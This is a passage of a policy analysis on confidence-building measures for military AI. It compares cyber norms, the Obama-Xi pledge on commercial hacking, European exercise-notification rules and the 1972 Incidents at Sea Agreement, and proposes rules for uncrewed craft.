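The working group's most practical product is a directory of contacts. The 2013 experts suggested that states exchange information on national contact points, and the 2015 experts recommended a directory. The directory opened in May 2024, eleven years after the 2013 suggestion. Each participating government can name diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN secretariat maintains the list and checks that the contacts respond.

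Suppose malicious software shuts down hospitals in one country, and investigators trace the traffic to servers in another. The first government's contact can ask the second government to disconnect the servers. Before anyone accuses it in public, the second government might reply that criminals have hijacked them. This matters because, as the 2015 experts warned, tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

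At the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Zimbabwe's delegate called the directory "one of the most practical achievements" of the working group and encouraged more states to join future simulations. Russia also wants to improve it, according to NAMIB. But EU Cyber Direct still lists making the directory a "functioning crisis-communication tool" as a task for the coming years. Military AI has no worldwide equivalent, though the United States and China have agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents.

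The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted eleven voluntary cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Under these measures, states share their national strategies and terminology, name contact points and can hold consultations when an incident risks causing political or military tension. The later measures cover protected communication channels and the reporting of vulnerabilities.

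These arrangements work best when the government being contacted did not order the attack. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a US-Russian channel, set up under a 2013 agreement on cyber incidents, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia did not disrupt the vote count, but it is unclear whether it had planned to or whether the warning had any effect.

### Did China steal less after its promise?

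The best evidence on compliance comes from a bilateral pledge made outside the UN process. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that FireEye's monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*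 (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

The legal site Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 compromises a month in 2014. If these were all new break-ins, the total for that year alone would be far above 262. FireEye calls them "active" compromises, so it presumably counted each break-in every month until it ended. Part of the fall may therefore reflect victims removing old intruders. FireEye also relied on data from its customers and products, and could have missed groups that had become better at hiding.

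The timing further weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suggested that Chinese officials might have wanted to avoid bad publicity before Xi's visit. American newspapers were also reporting then that Obama was preparing sanctions, so the effect of the negotiations is hard to separate from that of the threat of sanctions.

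FireEye attributed the longer decline to public exposure of Chinese hacking, American pressure, and Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign. The company's analysts had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, and American prosecutors indicted five of its officers in May 2014. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, cited both events. The former prosecutor John Carlin, who had overseen the government's campaign against economic espionage, also emphasised the indictments, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Both men had reason to credit their own organisations' work, but the indictments do fit the timing. Xi's reorganisation of military cyber forces fits less well because it came at the end of 2015, after most of the decline. The anti-corruption campaign began earlier and could have discouraged officers from using state resources for private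 theft.

China-based hackers kept breaking into corporate networks after the pledge. FireEye saw 13 groups do so in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files about navigation software from an American technology company. Such software could help a military or a commercial competitor, so an outsider could not tell whether the group had broken the pledge without knowing who would use the files. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) quotes a FireEye analyst who thought China was "recalculating" its use of espionage, not giving it up.

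By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency had said publicly that China was violating the agreement. In December American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain, Australia and other governments joined in the accusation, which China denied. The United States and China were by then in a trade war, so Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship. The pledge required almost nothing of Washington, so a few years of reduced theft would have made it worthwhile even if it contributed only a little to the earlier restraint.

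### Attacks on power grids and satellites

The norm on critical infrastructure has a worse record. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed it, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack and blamed their unit for NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, days after the UN talks broke down. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat cut internet connections in Ukraine and disrupted the remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia. Russia, which had a diplomat in the group that wrote the norm, denies such accusations.

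The norm on critical infrastructure covers activity that damages it or impairs its operation, so a state can argue that gaining access and waiting does not violate the norm. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of US energy, water and transport operators, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict.

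The norms give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse each other. At the July 2026 plenary, Ukraine's delegate described public attribution and sanctions as a joint protest against malicious behaviour. Having that standard is useful, but it has not stopped Russia. The pledge on commercial theft probably had more effect because it was narrower, the victims could detect many violations, and Washington had threatened specific penalties.

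### What a victim of military AI could see

It is often easier to identify who used a military AI system than who carried out a cyber operation. A drone has a physical launch point, and its wreckage may identify the manufacturer. Armed forces also usually operate their own weapons, whereas FireEye's 72 groups may have included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers whom Beijing did not fully control. It is much harder to establish what the software did. Survivors of a strike may know which air force bombed them but not how long an officer spent on the target list.

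Which norms outsiders can monitor depends partly on who holds the evidence. FireEye could count intrusions because the evidence was on its customers' computers, and the company had a commercial interest in finding and publicising it. Evidence about a targeting system's errors is mostly in the records of the force that uses it. Journalists sometimes obtain such evidence, as +972 did with Lavender, but outsiders cannot count these errors from month to month. A pledge to exercise "appropriate" human judgment would therefore be harder to monitor than the Obama-Xi pledge, and even compliance with that pledge was difficult to judge when stolen files had both military and commercial uses.

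The legal debate on military AI began further ahead than the one on cyber operations. Cyber diplomats took nine years to agree that international law applied and another eight to name the law of armed conflict in an expert report. Governments agreed in 2019 that this law applies fully to autonomous weapons. But they still disagree about whether it requires human control, and the cyber talks suggest that it takes longer to settle how the law applies than whether it does. Just Security similarly argued in 2017 that the real difficulty was deciding when and how accepted rules apply to cyber operations.

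The norm protecting emergency response teams may be the best model for a new rule. Those teams repair damage for everyone, so attacking them makes any incident harder to contain. States could similarly agree not to interfere in peacetime with the links other states use to recall or shut down their uncrewed craft. Operators would notice a lost link immediately, but they would still have to rule out a fault. Few militaries would keep such a promise in wartime, when jamming is among the main defences against drones.

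## What could rival militaries usefully tell each other about their AI?

The force that uses a military AI system holds most of the evidence about how it behaves, so rivals have to guess, and planners who know little about an opponent tend to assume the worst. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) rest on the idea that some disclosures would make both sides safer. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which governments rush AI into service with too little testing because they fear that others will do so first. A government that knew its rival was still testing could take longer over its own tests. But disclosure helps in this way only if the truth is less alarming than the guess, because a government that found its rival further ahead than it had thought would probably hurry more.

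Openness can also help a government tell an accident from an attack. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran did not believe the American explanation that it was a mistake. If a navy has explained in peacetime when its defences can fire and how they treat civilian aircraft, the victims' government can check the navy's account of a disaster against that earlier explanation.

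Detailed disclosures also make promises riskier to break. A military that says its engineers retest a weapon after every software update has broken its word if they skip a test, but it is unclear what would violate a pledge of "responsible" use. Puscas (2024) reports in the UNIDIR study *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that governments have reacted sternly when others abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary practices, such as reporting on nuclear activities.

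### Notice of exercises in Europe

During the Cold War, each alliance in Europe worried that the other could use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to warn each other of their biggest exercises. The Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, extended this to smaller exercises and added ways to check that states were complying.

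| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Threshold for notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check declared units |
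| Data on forces | None | None | Yearly exchange on units, major weapons and budgets |

The Helsinki rules left large gaps. The Soviet Union, for example, had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its frontier with other European participants. The Stockholm agreement became possible when the Soviet government accepted on-site inspection in the late summer of 1986. A year later, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Stockholm rules also restricted military activity, since no state could hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops without announcing it over a year ahead.

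The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* requires the first state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to the other states within a year, a provision that would suit new technology well. The document's commitments are politically binding, and according to the document, the latest revision ended an 11-year deadlock over updating them.

Compliance was already poor before 2022. Belarus and Russia declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the number that would have obliged them to admit observers, while some Western governments expected several times as many. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its build-up near the border. Russia gave no explanation, and its silence provided some warning of the invasion it launched later that month. Russia has since stopped supplying its yearly data.

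Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside Europe should model measures for military AI on that document. The measures would need new thresholds, because 200 people could launch a swarm of 5,000 drones and an agreement that counted troops would not require them to tell anyone.

### What each disclosure would give away

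At a workshop in May 2024, UNIDIR asked officials from every UN regional group to score possible AI measures from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact. The scores reflect only the states that attended, but they show which measures governments begin to hesitate over.

**Doctrine and weapon reviews.** A ministry could publish its doctrine and the steps of its legal reviews without releasing the review of any particular weapon. It could reveal even less by naming only the officials who approve worrisome systems, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. A rival would learn who is responsible and roughly how long approval takes. The easiest way to cheat is to publish a strict procedure and then waive it. Officials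 at the UNIDIR workshop rated publishing review procedures 3.0 for acceptability, compared with 3.3 for funding the training of reviewers. They rated regular talks between militaries about situations that might escalate 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact, perhaps because talking commits nobody to anything further.

**Test methods.** Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes responses from fellow members of a US-Chinese Track II dialogue. One of them, the former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, proposes that the two countries exchange principles and documents on testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), but "not code". Each side would learn what the other considers good enough, but it might also copy the other's methods and build better weapons, which Horowitz and Scharre regard as the main drawback. A dishonest government could also describe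 tests it doesn't run. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, says that trust needs clear claims, evidence and accountability, and a test manual provides only the claims.

**Notice of drone exercises.** Kahl also wants the two militaries to announce exercises with drone swarms and to share safety lessons afterwards. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, would add notice of deployments and reports after operations. A notice reveals the time, place and rough size of an exercise, and the rival will point its sensors there. Kahl warns that outsiders can hardly tell drones that use AI from those that don't, so a workable rule would probably be based on how many drones are in the air at once, regardless of their software.

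The obvious way to fake a notice is to call an attack an exercise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government sees a large drone launch near its border and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is the start of an attack. If honest states give notice nine times in ten, and attackers send a false notice three times in ten, a notice lowers the estimate to about 8 per cent (0.06 out of 0.78). But a launch without notice raises it to about 64 per cent, so a clerk who forgets to send the message could cause the alarm that the rule was meant to prevent. If attackers sent notices as often as honest states did, a notice would not change the estimate.

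Sisson distinguishes errors in an AI model that engineers can identify, errors they cannot identify, and signals distorted by natural causes. Kahl proposes turning such categories into a joint list, and Sun proposes that each side log cases where a system did something its operators did not expect. The list itself would reveal almost nothing sensitive, and in a crisis both sides would mean the same thing by "sensor fault". However, a government could attack deliberately and blame an unidentifiable error. To discourage this, the two sides could agree that whichever one blames an unexplained error must ground similar machines until engineers find the cause. A rival could partly observe the grounding, and an attacker would be reluctant to do it.

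**Visits.** The A Coruña text already encourages states to explore visits, and UN experts recommended them for space launch sites in 2013. Visitors to a test range would see launchers, crews and routines, and might also notice the antennas and learn how competent the operators are. Because the host can choose a good day and load special software for the demonstration, a visit is better evidence about people and equipment than about code.

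**Incident reports.** In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker off Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to Shoker and colleagues, new touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed. American investigators published a report that could help other navies avoid the same mistake, but rivals could also learn from it how badly American sailors had understood their own controls. The workshop could not settle what would count as an AI incident or how to ensure accurate reports. The simplest way to cheat is to leave incidents out, so it makes sense to begin with incidents that both sides saw and neither can deny.

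### Two navies exchange test procedures

Suppose the navies of countries A and B both have frigates with software that identifies incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires at them without an order. Each navy sends the other its test procedures, but not its code or test results. Under A's procedures, crews may use automatic mode only during a missile attack. Before each software release, including updates, engineers must simulate 3,000 passes by civilian aircraft and reject the release if the software fires at any of them. A named admiral signs the result.

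If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, B's engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For A's test of 3,000 trials, that limit is one in a thousand. In a strait where 50 airliners pass a ship every day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a shot at an airliner every 20 days on average, if the ship stayed in automatic mode. So even if A runs the test honestly, the result would not show that automatic mode is safe in busy airspace, and the rule about when crews may use that mode matters more than the test. B could ask how A enforces the rule, or suggest a longer test.

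B might also notice that the document never mentions small drones or jamming and conclude that A has not tested for them, which would help B in a war. A should therefore share the civilian part of the procedure in full but leave out the speeds, approach angles and decoys in the missile part. Dividing the procedure this way also reduces the problem Horowitz and Scharre raise. If B copies A's test for airliners, B's ships become less dangerous in peacetime without becoming much better at stopping A's missiles.

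B still does not know whether A ran the trials, how they came out or which version of the software a given frigate carries. Nor does it know how the two navies' systems would react to each other, because each navy tests alone. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, warns that risks may emerge from interactions among systems, operators and crises. B also does not know how A's crews will behave, and tests of the software alone would miss human mistakes such as those made in the Vincennes case. Shoker and colleagues recount that the captain of a ship near the Vincennes correctly judged the Iranian aircraft to be civilian, but said nothing because he trusted the cruiser's more advanced Aegis system. Aegis did eventually identify the airliner as civilian, but its operators kept to their first reading.

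Suppose that A's frigate shoots down one of B's slow, unarmed surveillance drones, and A blames the software. B has the document and can ask whether the ship was in automatic mode. If it was, A has to identify the missile attack that justified using that mode, and if it wasn't, somebody gave an order. A may still lie, but its story has to fit both its own procedures and B's radar records. Without the exchange, B would have had only A's word and its own suspicions. Proving what the frigate's code did would require inspecting it, which is a much harder problem.

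### Weaknesses, lies and trade secrets

Military officers object that openness exposes weaknesses. Kahl concedes that the transparency needed to build confidence may create security vulnerabilities, real or perceived, and fears of espionage. The weaker side has more to fear, since uncertainty about its forces may help deter an attack. This is a good argument against sharing test results or known faults, but not against giving notice of an exercise that the other side's satellites will see anyway, or sharing tests that protect airliners.

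The objection that states could lie is harder to answer. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing. The Soviet Union filed voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from 1987 while it ran a vast secret weapons programme. Honest states have also filed poor declarations. Puscas describes the declarations as scant and inconsistent, partly because officials lack time or their agencies fail to coordinate, and notes complaints that the forms could fall behind the science. A rival cannot easily tell a careless declaration from a deceitful one. Forms about AI could also become outdated sooner, because AI changes faster than most laboratory work.

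This is another reason to prefer, as Shugart does, measures based on behaviour that a rival can observe. For example, a rival can check a statement that a patrol drone will turn back at a certain line more easily than a statement about how well its software recognises ships. UN experts on space security separated measures on behaviour from measures on capabilities in 2013, and the United Service Institution of India's *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military* does the same.

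Private companies complicate all of these measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are driving AI. Unless its contract obliges the supplier to explain, a ministry that buys a commercial model may not know what data went into it or why an update changed its behaviour, and so cannot tell a rival. Companies publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues caution that outsiders struggle to verify these documents, and that rivals might overstate or understate what their models can do. A public card may also contain little information about a version that a military has adapted for its own network.

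Companies sometimes act before governments do. According to Puscas, when governments spent years failing to agree on measures for space, satellite operators began to define good practice themselves to protect their investments. AI suppliers have a similar interest in common test methods, but less reason to report failures that might lose them a contract.

### What was in use by December 2026

Few of these measures are in use between rivals. Those in use include published principles, the UN exchanges of June 2026, and unofficial talks such as the Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019.

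The agreement Trump and Xi reached in September goes further, at least on paper. Lonergan reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The White House promised another exchange of views by November. The agreed channel is for "SI incidents", which could cover anything from a drone misfiring to a chatbot helping a hacker. There appears to be no public record of rival militaries exchanging AI test methods, announcing swarm exercises under an agreed rule or sending each other reports of AI failures.

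## Would an incidents-at-sea agreement work for autonomous systems?

Rival forces can agree on rules for encounters without revealing much about their equipment. American and Soviet naval officers did so in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It would need rules for situations that the 1972 negotiators never faced, such as a vessel with nobody aboard to answer the radio.

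### Collisions, and the rules of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews flew low over each other's ships, bumped hulls and practised attacks on each other. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. A year later a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier Essex and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes both accidents as part of nearly a decade of such encounters.

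The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to agree on a text. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits their practical approach and the lack of political attention. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit. Its main rules are short:

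- Ships keep well clear of each other and do not hinder the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another stays at a safe distance and does not embarrass or endanger it.
- Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges.
- Ships keep out of the way of vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
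- Pilots approach with great caution and do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft.

Ships use international signals and a special table of codes to explain what they are doing. One code means that a ship is doing oceanographic work. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review the agreement. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

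The agreement does not set a minimum distance. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances and the US Navy did not. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question, but they still had not settled it 45 years later.

### Why fewer incidents followed

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. He takes the figures from another author, and American-Soviet relations were improving anyway, so the agreement may explain only part of the fall. Evidence from periods when relations were worse is more useful. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo says that no serious incidents occurred between them. In 1985, after several years of renewed hostility, US Navy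 Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. It is much less certain whether the agreement prevented a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concludes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

The yearly review seems to have mattered most. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how it survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the United States could seek redress at the review, and that a postponement might let the Soviets claim the agreement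 had lapsed and needed renegotiating. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The hosts' remark helps explain why the arrangement worked. Officers on both sides had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, regardless of disputes between their governments. They could also trade concessions. Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, it stopped, and that the US Navy changed how its pilots intercepted Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Such exchanges are easier in a closed meeting, where neither navy has to admit fault in public. Pedrozo adds that the Soviet navy gained prestige from a relationship with the US Navy that the Soviet army did not have.

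The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that were exercising a disputed right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2016. Moss reports that delegations still met in Rhode Island the following year to discuss violations.

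### Later agreements, and the trouble with China

Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The table compares the 1972 agreement with later ones that are relevant to drones.

| Agreement | Main content | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1972 | Rules on and over the high seas, with a yearly review | Not covered |
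| US-Soviet, 1989 | Rules on border crossings, lasers and interference with command networks | No specific rules |
| US-China, 1998 | Consultations on safety at sea, without rules of behaviour | No specific rules |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Non-binding safety rules and signals for Pacific navies | Mentions aircraft but excludes vessels |
| US-China, 2014 and 2015 | Non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Seems to exclude vessels; unclear for aircraft |
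| UK-Russia protocol, 2021 | Amendments to a 1986 incidents-at-sea agreement | Deletes the word "manned" from the definitions |

The 1989 *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990) extended the approach to land and to accidental border crossings. Raynova (2016) sets out its procedures in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. A side that detects harmful interference with its command network may tell the other, which must quickly stop the interference if it finds that it is the cause. If soldiers stray across a border, the host country looks after them, protects their equipment and helps them leave. Both procedures would suit a drone that drifts off course because its radio link is jammed.

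The agreements with China have worked less well. The 1998 agreement only requires the two militaries to talk. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the special meeting to discuss the collision did not take place until September. The 2014 and 2015 texts do contain rules, but CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the full report behind Shugart's article, records several later close approaches by Chinese warships.

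In 2012 Pedrozo, who had advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, gave several reasons why a copy of the 1972 agreement would fail with China. He thought it would flatter a navy with no aircraft carriers, a reason that has weakened now that China has three. A reason that still holds is that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to sail freely near other countries' coasts, whereas China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its own. Pedrozo also pointed out that civilian agencies, fishing boats and cargo ships carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. An agreement between navies would not have covered the two cargo ships that tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable in 2009.

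Shugart thinks Beijing makes American operations near China feel risky in order to discourage them. If he is right, China would be making a concession by accepting a rule that made encounters there safer, and it would get little in return as long as its ships seldom patrol off California.

### What has happened to drones

These rules mostly don't cover drones. Under the 2014 US-China memorandum, commanders should avoid shining lasers at people, but Shugart finds nothing in it about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. The memorandum also bars each side from salvaging the other's military vessels without consent, but this protection apparently doesn't extend to uncrewed vessels.

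In December 2016, a Chinese boat seized an underwater drone off the Philippines as the crew of the USNS Bowditch were about to recover it. The drone was a glider, a slow craft that collects data on temperature and salinity. The crew asked for it back by radio without success, but China returned it five days later.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby.

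After the Black Sea collision of March 2023, Russia denied that its fighter had touched the American MQ-9 drone and complained that the drone was flying with its transponder off. Both countries took an interest in the wreckage, and American officials said they had remotely erased sensitive software. CNAS concludes that new rules would probably not have prevented the collision but would have made it harder for Russia to defend its fuel-dumping, which the Americans had on video.

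In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus had warned Poland that drones were approaching and said that jamming had sent them off course. The warning reached the right people that night, but it did not settle whether the intrusion was an accident. Poland concluded that Russia had sent the drones deliberately.

### The proposed agreement

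In their 2021 study for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military craft, especially in the air and at sea. It would not have to be legally binding, but governments would need to write it down. It would set rules of behaviour and provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas and for consultations between militaries, possibly with a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous craft and keeping them out of agreed areas.

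Like Shugart, they favour rules about behaviour that a rival can observe. They would also prefer rules that a side harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

One such rule could be that an autonomous craft fires only after someone has fired at it. A state could announce this "shoot-second" policy on its own, and if its rivals copied it, no craft following the policy would start a fight. This is more realistic for drones than for crewed ships, since a drone has no crew to put at risk by waiting for the first shot. The policy would still need to define an attack. A drone could fire first while following its instructions if its software mistook a flare for a missile.

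Before the First World War, the rules for capturing merchant ships were designed for surface ships. A submarine that surfaced to obey them became an easy target, so navies soon abandoned the rules. They would probably also abandon a rule that made drones useless.

The proposal has had little official attention, and there appears to be no public record of a government proposing a draft agreement. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, suggested measures for military AI based on the 1972 agreement. A charitable fund later gave CNAS $100,000 to develop the idea, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a workshop participant who thought the subject had received more hours of work that day than in all the time before. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and Remler were still asking what would happen if two countries' autonomous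 drone ships collided.

### What negotiators would have to settle

Horowitz and Scharre consider marking craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. This is probably too ambitious, because a craft can switch modes during a patrol and even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. According to CNAS, outsiders can verify lights, markings and broadcasts, but not whether a craft is steering itself. A simpler label would identify the craft as uncrewed and give a contact. It would prevent some mistakes but not a deliberate seizure. American officials said the glider taken in 2016, for example, carried a notice in English identifying it as US property.

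A fighter pilot can signal intent by tilting a wing to show the missiles underneath. Drones would need an equivalent, such as agreed signals for "returning to base" and "control lost". In February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. The US military said the drone's intent was unclear.

Moss argues that fixed distances have become more practical, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and modern sensors work from further away. Autonomy strengthens his case, because an officer can interpret "well clear", but a programmer has to give the software a number, and two navies might as well choose the same one. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (2021) offers a compromise, under which British and Russian ships would have to make radio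 contact, but not turn away, when closer than two nautical miles by day or three at night. The protocol also bans deliberate jamming of communications. It was not yet in force in June 2021, eight months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

When a warship radios a drone, someone has to answer. Shugart notes that uncrewed craft may not carry equipment for the usual frequencies, so an agreement could require the craft to relay calls to an operator who is always on duty.

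Civilian rules will help only partly. The international collision regulations apply to warships too, but they were written for ships with a lookout and a master on board. According to Shugart, their provisions on lights, sound signals, distress signals and the responsibilities of remote operators need to change. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships for 2025 and a mandatory one for 2028. It later postponed them to May 2026 and 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so navies would have to adopt its useful parts themselves.

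**Recovery.** An agreement could require anyone who finds a lost craft to report it, leave it unopened and return it within a fixed number of days. Finders would be strongly tempted to look inside. The rule is more likely to protect ocean gliders than drones carrying secret sensors, whose owners will prefer to erase the data.

Governments would have to decide whether destroying a drone is comparable to attacking a crewed ship. Trump's decision in 2019 suggests that leaders see a large difference, but one case does not establish a norm, and the next president might decide otherwise.

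### A boat that does not stop

Suppose country B's frigate is stopped on the high seas at night while divers repair its rudder. Country A is watching it with an unarmed, uncrewed boat three nautical miles away. The boat's satellite link fails, and a software fault sends it towards the frigate at 30 knots, so it will arrive in six minutes.

With no rules for drones, the captain sees a small, fast, unlit object and knows that Ukrainian drone boats have sunk Russian warships. Nobody answers the radio. The crew flash a light and fire a flare, but the boat's software recognises neither. They jam its frequencies in case someone is steering it, which makes it harder for A's operators to regain control. When the boat is one mile and two minutes away, the captain opens fire and sinks it. A's commanders know only that they lost contact and that their boat then disappeared beside B's frigate. They suspect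 that B jammed the boat from the start, and send a warship to recover the wreckage.

Now suppose the two navies have an agreement. A gave notice of the patrol days earlier, and the boat shows the agreed lights and broadcasts a contact frequency. A's duty officer answers the frigate's call and admits the operators have lost control. The boat transmits the agreed warning and, after one minute without a link, its software shuts off the engine. By then the boat has covered half a mile, so it stops well short of the divers. A collects the boat, and the attachés exchange reports.

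If the engine does not stop, the captain may still have to sink the boat. But A has already admitted that nobody controls it, and the agreement could allow a ship to disable a runaway craft inside one mile. The states would then discuss the loss at the next yearly review. An attacker could fake a runaway boat by showing the correct lights and sending a calm radio message, so the captain should enforce the one-mile limit whatever the boat broadcasts.

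### Drones that states want to lose

Governments may not want their drones to be so predictable. If one country's boats always stop after a minute without a communications link, a rival can jam one whenever it likes and tow it away. The stopping rule would need to come with a ban on jamming and a duty to return captured craft, and navies would certainly keep a different setting for war. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that American forces need expendable weapons that can finish a mission with their communications cut. A peacetime agreement could leave those wartime missions unrestricted, but the same craft might patrol the same waters in peace and in war.

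Ambiguity is also useful in peacetime. A state can send a drone towards a rival's ship to see how the ship's defences react, and blame a malfunction if something goes wrong. An agreement would weaken that excuse, so a government that relies on it has reason not to sign. A government that mainly fears accidents would lose less by signing, especially if the rules did not require it to disclose how autonomous its drones are.

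A better objection is that drones are expendable. Losing a machine instead of a crew can make it easier to back down, as it seems to have done in 2019. If an agreement gave a drone the full status of a warship, leaders might feel obliged to retaliate for its loss. It would be safer to require an explanation and the return of the wreckage, without promising to treat the loss like an attack on a crew.

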